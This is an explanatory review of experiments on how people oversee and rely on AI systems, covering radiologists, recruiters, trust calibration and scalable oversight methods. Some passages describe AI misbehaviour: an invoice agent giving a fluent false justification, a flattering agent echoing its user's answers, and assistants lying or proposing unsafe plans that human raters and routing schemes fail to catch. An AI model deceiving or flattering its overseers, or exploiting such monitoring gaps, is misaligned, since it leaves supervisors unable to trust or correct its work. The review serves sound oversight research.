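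The positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes. Its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which means that, under the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Berger and colleagues examined three studies with case-by-case data and found that participants came to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful signals to learn from. This reduces the losses from false overrides, but someone who learned to follow the AI every time would only match its performance. To do better than the AI alone, they would have to learn which of its answers to reject.

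An accounts payable supervisor would rarely get such feedback, because mistakes may come to light months later or not at all.

### Experiments with generative AI

Most systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The most recent studies in it were somewhat more encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

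That improvement does not continue in experiments with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a new meta-analysis of 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the first one. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

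Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a test of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI's work. Those 171 may be unrepresentative, since researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so probably few of the results come from the newest models.

As before, AI improved people's performance most where it outperformed them. The AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and did about as well as they did on creation tasks. Teams did better relative to both people alone and the better of the two when people and AI did different parts of the work. Unlike in 2024, people also gained more when the AI explained itself. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the researchers examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of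 comparisons, and the features often occur together.

Vaccaro and colleagues themselves relied on AI agents that work faster than any human reviewer. The agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI auditor from a different model family checked another 30. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers warn that different models can make similar mistakes and that larger independent checks are still needed.

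### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Many of the experiments in these meta-analyses used students or online workers, who may have little skill or interest in the task. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues instead recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

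Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimates added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. Some saw different patients in each condition. Others saw the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. A third group read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI's estimate changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

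The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history did improve it. The AI's estimates raised accuracy when the AI was very confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. They also made radiologists who were unsure of their own reading more accurate, and those who were confident less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a person combines two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they do not:

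log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(the radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A perfect reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own (b and d both equal 1), and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also ignored the fact that the AI had read the same X-ray, a mistake called correlation neglect.

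The two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of illness at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's estimate would multiply the odds by 4, giving a 50% chance. But the radiologist can already see most of what the AI found, so its estimate should multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5, d = 1) multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 33%, moving too far towards the AI despite having discounted it.

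This explains how more information can make an expert's decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, because they adjust their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can make them adjust too far. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people give AI too little weight.

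Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each case, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI, and few to a radiologist using it. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists using the AI.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI might have done better if it had seen the clinical history, as the panel did. The radiologists in the experiment also had little chance to learn, since they saw only 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, whereas in a hospital they might work with it for months.

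### Recruiters who stopped paying attention

The radiologists took about as long to read a case with the AI as without it, so they were not using it to avoid work. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters did cut back their effort, and those with a better AI cut back more.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The recruiters got feedback on their first 12 decisions, but not on the 32 that counted towards the results. They earned about $40 an hour on average,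 plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the 75% accurate AI. Those with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Those with the less accurate AI also learned to work with it better.

Dell'Acqua's model shows why this can be a sensible choice for the recruiter. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 unit to them, and reading an application closely guarantees the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units. Close reading is then worth 0.9 units, so they read the application if the AI's advice leaves them 85% sure, but accept the advice if it leaves them 95% sure. Better advice therefore makes the recruiter better off, even though their accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

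The result depends on how accurate close reading is. If it were right only 97% of the time, an AI that left the recruiter 95% sure would still lower accuracy, but one that left them 99% sure would raise it. As the AI improves, the combined decisions can therefore get worse before they get better. The model also suggests that a company could keep recruiters reading by paying them more for accuracy, since the company loses more from a bad hire than the recruiter does.

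Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference in results between the better and worse AI. They were more willing to use their own judgment, and this helped them improve on the 75% AI's recommendations. With the perfect AI, the same habit made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters, because they sometimes overruled it even though they knew it was always right.

In his own summary, Dell'Acqua claims only that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says they also did worse than recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua's experiment is narrower than ordinary recruitment, where managers care about more than mathematics and the job involves more than an hour's work.

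### Why rare errors are harder to spot

A supervisor has less reason to look closely at an AI agent that is right 99% of the time than at either of Dell'Acqua's imperfect systems. Even a supervisor who wants to check everything may stop paying attention after approving hundreds of correct invoices in a row, because, as Bainbridge observed, people cannot watch for long when little happens.

Doubts also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose that a supervisor feels uneasy about 30% of wrong invoices and 5% of correct ones. If the agent is right 90% of the time, 1,000 invoices produce 30 justified doubts and 45 unjustified ones. If it is right 99% of the time, they produce three justified doubts and about 50 unjustified ones. The supervisor is just as perceptive, but only about 6% of their doubts are correct. After following up dozens of false alarms, they may reasonably start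 to ignore their doubts and miss the three errors they would have caught. Feedback could make this worse, because they would keep learning that their doubts were unfounded.

The experiments in this section provide little evidence of how large these effects are, because the AI systems in them make frequent mistakes. The studies that Berger and colleagues examined typically had sessions of 30 cases. In a session of that length, about three quarters of participants would see no errors from an AI that was right 99% of the time. Showing each participant ten errors would take about 1,000 cases per person. People may correct a much larger share of errors when an AI is wrong a quarter of the time than a supervisor would with one that hardly ever fails.

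If rare errors are expensive enough, they can still justify having a person check the work, as in the earlier invoice example. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are, but many of the experiments in their meta-analysis report only overall accuracy.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used a hospital system's records to follow nearly 400 radiologists as they began using an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time or inclination to disagree. The rejection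 rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations without data on how many of the flags they accepted in the second year were wrong.

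## Experiments on how trust in AI forms

The radiologists in the hospital study came to rely on their AI more, but they did not necessarily trust it more. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and circumstances such as workload affect whether they do it.

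### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines and grouped the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

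Suppose a manager has seen Heath Ledger, the invoice agent, handle 500 routine invoices correctly. A builder then sends the first bill for a project that the company pays for in stages. The agent's past performance is little help in predicting whether it will handle this bill correctly. The manager would learn more from knowing that the agent matches each invoice to a single purchase order (process) and that its designers built it for routine bills (purpose). Lee and See argue that trust is more fragile when it rests on only one kind of information.

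People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore recommend calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that a large change in reliability produces a large change in trust, and be specific, so that a manager can trust an agent to match invoices but not to spot fraud.

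People inclined to trust machines can still monitor them carefully. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, as most employee surveys do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that questionnaires do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with language models, participants who said they relied on the system more did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

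Researchers can measure reliance directly by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates, which cover cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong.
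- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is how often people keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose a clerk and an agent disagree about 60 invoices. The agent is right about 40 of them, and the clerk switches to its answer on 30 of those, giving a RAIR of 75%. The clerk is right about the other 20 and keeps their own answer on 8, giving an RSR of 40%. By switching, the clerk gains 30 correct answers and loses 12, so they finish with 38 right instead of 20. They would have had 40 right if they had accepted all the agent's answers.

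| How the clerk responds | RAIR | RSR | Right out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Switches 70% of the time, at random | 70% | 30% | 34 |
| As in the example | 75% | 40% | 38 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 40 |
| Switches only when the agent is right | 100% | 100% | 60 |

A clerk who cannot tell good advice from bad switches equally often in both kinds of case, so their RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. The clerk in the example reaches 115%, which shows a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

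Suppose the company persuades this clerk to trust the agent more, and the clerk then switches to its answer 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. RAIR rises to 85%, RSR falls to 30%, and the clerk gets 40 invoices right instead of 38. The clerk gains only because the agent is right in most of the disagreements. Their judgement is no better, since the two rates still add up to 115%. If the clerk had been right about 40 of the invoices and the agent about 20, the same increase in trust would have reduced the number of correct answers from 31 to 29.

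### Aversion after seeing errors

People can reject a system even after watching it outperform them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how successful business students had been. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some people saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more students would determine their bonus.

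Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened when participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model's predictions and another person's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen its results, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that made this comparison.

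In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting school students' maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they could not change its predictions. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. In a later study with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. About 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust its predictions.

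People who could make small adjustments were generally more accurate because more of them used the model. Their adjustments did not necessarily improve its forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's changes to algorithmic forecasts often make them worse. In the airline task, participants who could change ten predictions by any amount did no better than those who could change none, although far more of them chose the model. A little control can therefore persuade people to accept a better system, but a company should limit how much they can change its forecasts if their changes tend to introduce errors.

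### Preferring algorithms to other people

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

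Logg and colleagues found that participants who thought advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. The differences were similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

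The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment. In an experiment that used the airline task, 88% of participants chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. Seventy experts, all US national security professionals, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who gave it more weight.

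These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer the model, or had no clear preference, before they saw its results. The two sets of experiments also asked people to compare different things. Someone may prefer an algorithm's judgement to a stranger's but still prefer their own to both. Aversion is most likely in an experienced supervisor who has seen an agent make mistakes.

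People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. Participants should have adopted this advice almost completely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it. They moved about a quarter of the way towards advice from one randomly chosen person, when moving halfway would have been best.

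### Explanations and fluent wrong answers

Explanations give people information about an AI's process but do not reliably help them decide when to follow it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded that explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance and that many studies had found them harmful. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on combined performance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of explanations and other aids. Seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the findings may not apply to people who know the work well.

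RAIR and RSR help explain these mixed results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that gave examples with ones that listed the features behind the AI's answer. RAIR was higher with examples, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%, but RSR was lower than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. The examples seem to have made people follow the AI more in general, including when they had been right and it was wrong. The ranges are too wide to say which effect was larger.

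Explanations in ordinary language had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. Participants followed the advice more often when it was explained, but the researchers found no evidence that the increase was larger for correct advice than for incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people got better at spotting errors.

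A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people given long written explanations tended to believe those that sounded plausible, without checking closely whether they were accurate or logical. For example, an invoice agent might explain that a bill is higher than the purchase order "because of the agreed fuel surcharge". That explanation would reassure a busy manager even if no such agreement existed, but a link to the contract would let the manager check.

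In the *Varied Explanations* experiment, people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence. But the result fits the earlier fact-checking experiment, in which raters did well when they saw the evidence without a verdict.

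### Stated confidence and flattery

A confidence figure helps a supervisor only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose an agent marks every invoice "95% certain" and gets 95% of them right. The figure is correct on average, but it doesn't help the supervisor choose which invoices to check. Even figures that vary from case to case may not help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis and did not raise the average accuracy of the radiologists who read chest X-rays.

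People's confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, participants rated the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth. Their ratings rose by 8.6 points after advice labelled as coming from an "algorithm", but by 4.5 points after the same advice labelled as coming from "other people". Lee and See cite research on the effect of wording, in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, while more tentative software appealed to submissive people. A company could therefore make an agent more persuasive by changing its tone, without improving its work or its supervisor's judgement.

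A system that flatters its user may even change its answer to match theirs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the invoice agent had repeated the clerk's first answer in all 60 disputed cases, the clerk would have had 20 right instead of 38, and would probably have felt more certain about all 60 answers. RAIR and RSR would not capture this loss because they count only disagreements. To detect it, a company would need to compare the agent's answers when it can and cannot see the supervisor's opinion.

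### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A supervisor who answers before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply copy it, but may then hold on to their own too firmly. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, all participants answered first, and most moved less than halfway towards advice that was better than their own guess.

People who see the AI's answer first seem to stay closer to it. In the study of school maths results, participants who saw the model's prediction before entering their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for those who predicted without seeing it. Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate because the model was better than they were. A model worse than they were would have made them less accurate.

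None of these experiments randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show which order leads to more accurate answers. They suggest that answering first makes people more independent of the AI, which is most valuable when the supervisor has information the agent lacks. Answering first also means doing at least part of the work twice.

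Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice also affects how well laboratory results apply to offices. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and four showed them the AI's answer from the start (some did both). A manager who receives Heath Ledger's finished memo sees its recommendation before forming an opinion. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how often managers accept wrong advice.

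### Track records and admitted errors

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, seeing an accurate record of performance made participants' trust in a model less well calibrated, when it should have improved it. Participants who had seen neither the model's results nor their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66, so the justified preference for the model had disappeared. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model for the final ten students, but $1.38 by relying on themselves.

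The results might be different for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Predictions of a student's exact ranking are almost always off, so the participants saw frequent errors. An invoice agent that is right 99% of the time could look perfect for days. Its supervisor might begin with too much trust and lose too much of it after the first serious mistake. Schmutz and colleagues report a similar pattern in research on AI teammates, where trust tends to fall over time because people overestimate the AI at the start, whereas trust in all-human teams tends to grow.

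A company could try to prevent this by admitting from the start that the agent makes mistakes. Two experiments with the airline task give a rough idea of the effect. When Logg and colleagues said nothing about the model's errors, 66% of participants chose it over their own estimate. When Dietvorst and colleagues told people that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, 47% chose it. The experiments had different participants, and one group chose for a single estimate while the other chose for 20, so the warning may not explain the whole gap.

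A general warning also doesn't help a supervisor tell a good answer from a bad one. It would be more useful to tell the supervisor that the agent misread the currency on one supplier's invoices, because the supervisor could then distrust the agent's work on those invoices without becoming more suspicious of the rest.

### Increasing an agent's authority gradually

Many companies prefer to give an agent a little authority at first and extend it as trust grows. Dietvorst and colleagues' final study with adjustable models comes closest to testing this. In that study, 818 people made two rounds of predictions. In the first round, some had to use the model's predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them. The people who could adjust them were more satisfied, more tolerant of the model's errors and more likely to choose it for the second round. Over time, people with limited freedom to adjust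 were also more accurate than those with unlimited freedom.

This suggests that supervisors will accept an agent more readily if they start with some control over its output. Since a limit of 2 percentiles was about as acceptable as a limit of 10, a company might be able to reduce that control later without losing supervisors' support. But each participant in that comparison had only one limit, and people may object more to losing control than to having little from the start.

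Acceptance is also a poor reason to extend an agent's authority. A supervisor may approve of an agent because its mistakes have not yet been found. It is safer to extend its authority one function at a time, after checking a sample of its work on that function. For example, the company might let the agent approve invoices that exactly match an order but still require a person to review every new supplier and change of bank details.

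## Experiments on checking work the supervisor could not do

Checking a sample of an agent's work is useful only if the supervisor can recognise mistakes in it, which does not always require being able to do the work. Few people can solve a hard sudoku quickly, but anyone can check a finished one by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Scalable oversight methods rely on checking being easier than doing.

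### When checking is easier than doing

The difference is largest for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

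A long-range business plan is very hard to check. Suppose an AI agent recommends that a furniture chain open 40 shops in Poland over ten years. A manager can check the arithmetic and look up the rents, but the plan's quality depends on competitors, tastes and exchange rates over a decade. Judging those takes much the same skill as writing the plan. Catalini and colleagues argue that waiting for the outcome makes the check expensive. The outcome may not settle the question either. If the shops lose money, the plan may have been sensible but unlucky, and nobody will know what would have happened without it.

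Most office work mixes the two. The methods below try to move as much of it as possible towards the first kind.

### Automatic tests

An automatic test is a program that accepts or rejects work by a fixed rule. Before the agent starts, the supervisor writes down what a correct result must satisfy and keeps the test where the agent cannot change it. The program checks every result, and the supervisor reviews those that fail and anything the rule does not cover. For an invoice, a program can confirm that the line amounts add up to the total and that the bank details match the supplier's record.

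OpenAI's next mathematics release was only partly tested in this way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

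OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing a set of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the proofs not verified in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

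Where no machine check exists, a few specialists have to do the checking. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described research-level problems on which "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". One mathematician told reporters that just reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

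An August release had avoided this problem because it was much smaller, with only ten results. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first in October too. A company could likewise release the work from its agents that has passed its tests and hold the rest until someone has time to read it.

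Lean can confirm that a complete proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but people still have to check that this is the statement the mathematician meant. A missing condition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the proof will still pass. People also have to judge whether the result is worth having. Similarly, a program in accounts payable can confirm that an invoice matches its order, but not that the company needed the goods.

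### Sending only doubtful cases to people

When no test can settle whether an answer is right, a company can still try to send people only the answers most likely to be wrong, a method called routing by confidence. The AI system gives each answer a confidence score. The company compares past scores with past results to learn how often answers scored at 80%, for example, are right. It then chooses a threshold, accepts the answers above it and sends the rest to a person.

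In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. Some questions tested specialist knowledge or the ability to find facts online, others required reading a long text, and those from three of the datasets asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also recruited more than 420 people online, and at least three of them answered each question.

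The researchers dropped one dataset because the AI got 98.3% of it right, which left little to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them. The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, the majority of the human raters 49.9%, and the best routed combination 69.3%.

That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues calculate that an experiment like theirs would detect a real gain of this size only about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with no gain.

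Routing could not have improved accuracy much, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was right and people wrong about three times as often. A perfect router would have scored about 78%. The actual routing rules sent 93% to 99% of questions to the AI, and its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer instead. On the three deception datasets, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was often wrong with high confidence on those questions, and routing by confidence keeps such cases away from people.

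Results can be better when people and AI are more evenly matched. In the fact-checking experiment *Human-AI Complementarity*, described earlier, people were right 80.6% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues tried many more routing methods in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. They compared the raters with two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better. Some combinations did improve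 accuracy, but a company would have to know in advance which ones.

Sonnet's stated confidence was somewhat useful. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. But that is not accurate enough to identify the minority of cases in which a person would do better.

A company can also require a named person's approval for certain types of action. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) simulated this with an AI agent analysing archaeological data. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone but 0.63 with two simulated colleagues, because useful suggestions often didn't reach the final answer. When the team first agreed who knew what and who had to approve which actions, its score rose by 0.13. The experiment suggests that clear responsibilities help, but it cannot show how real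 approvers would behave, because the same language model played every member of the team.

### Showing people several candidate answers

When a doubtful case reaches the supervisor, the AI can try to help by showing its most likely answers with a short argument for each, so that the supervisor knows there is a choice to make. The supervisor reads the question, compares the answers with the source material, and picks one or writes their own.

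Xu and colleagues tried this on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with two candidate answers, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from raters adopting correct suggestions.

The AI's candidate answers helped most when they saved effort, for example by directing a rater to one passage in a long text. On tedious questions, however, raters used them as a shortcut. Raters also tended to favour the first candidate even when the second was right. The gain was much smaller when the researchers took the majority answer from several people, with accuracy rising only from 35.2% to 38.5%. A company that already has three people review each doubtful case may therefore gain little from showing them the AI's answers.

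Shi and colleagues changed the design to discourage people from just following the AI. They showed three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order and hid its confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the candidates and 62.5% without. But on items that Sonnet had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without the candidates to 20.6% with them. On one dataset about lying, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

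Raters judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% when they saw candidate answers. This loss matters for safety checks, but an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it because raters became better at approving safe plans. Accuracy also fell by 26.3 points on the fact-finding questions, which may be partly because the assistant could not search the web. The researchers also did not assign raters to conditions in a way that would isolate the effect of the help.

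### Splitting work into checkable parts

A manager who cannot judge the Polish expansion plan as a whole may be able to judge parts of it. The method starts with a written statement of the question the manager has to decide. The AI divides the work into smaller claims, assesses each one and states how confident it is. A person checks the doubtful claims, the AI combines the results into a conclusion, and the manager compares it with the original question. For the expansion plan, a property agent could confirm the rents, a lawyer the planning rules and the finance team the sales per square metre in existing shops, but nobody could look up whether Polish customers will like the furniture.

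In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average and sent a fifth of them to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on fact-finding, but these gains represent only four, two and two extra correct answers. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, or from six correct answers to one. Across all 122 questions, splitting lowered the majority's accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%.

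Splitting did not help to detect deception. The combined answers were wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test. The model had divided the transcripts by topic, so people might have checked whether an assistant's gardening advice was sound instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A manager could have the same problem with a report whose figures are all correct but selected in a misleading way.

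Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having Gemini state the overall aim and explain how each part related to it. Gemini could also split unresolved parts further before combining the answers into a final response for people to review. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, about a point above Gemini's own. This is the best result for splitting on a large set of tasks, but, as with showing candidate answers, accuracy fell on items that Gemini had got wrong, in this case from 36.2% to 21.8%.

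The division of labour may explain some of this. On the questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own. A manager who wants independent judgement on part of a plan should leave that part blank for people to fill in.

### AI critics and debates

An AI critic is a second system that looks for faults in the first one's work. The supervisor gives it the work and the original instructions, asks for specific objections with the location and evidence for each, and then checks them one at a time. A manager who would never have noticed that an expansion plan counts the same customers twice, on pages 6 and 19, can confirm it in a minute once the critic points it out.

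The best-known result comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

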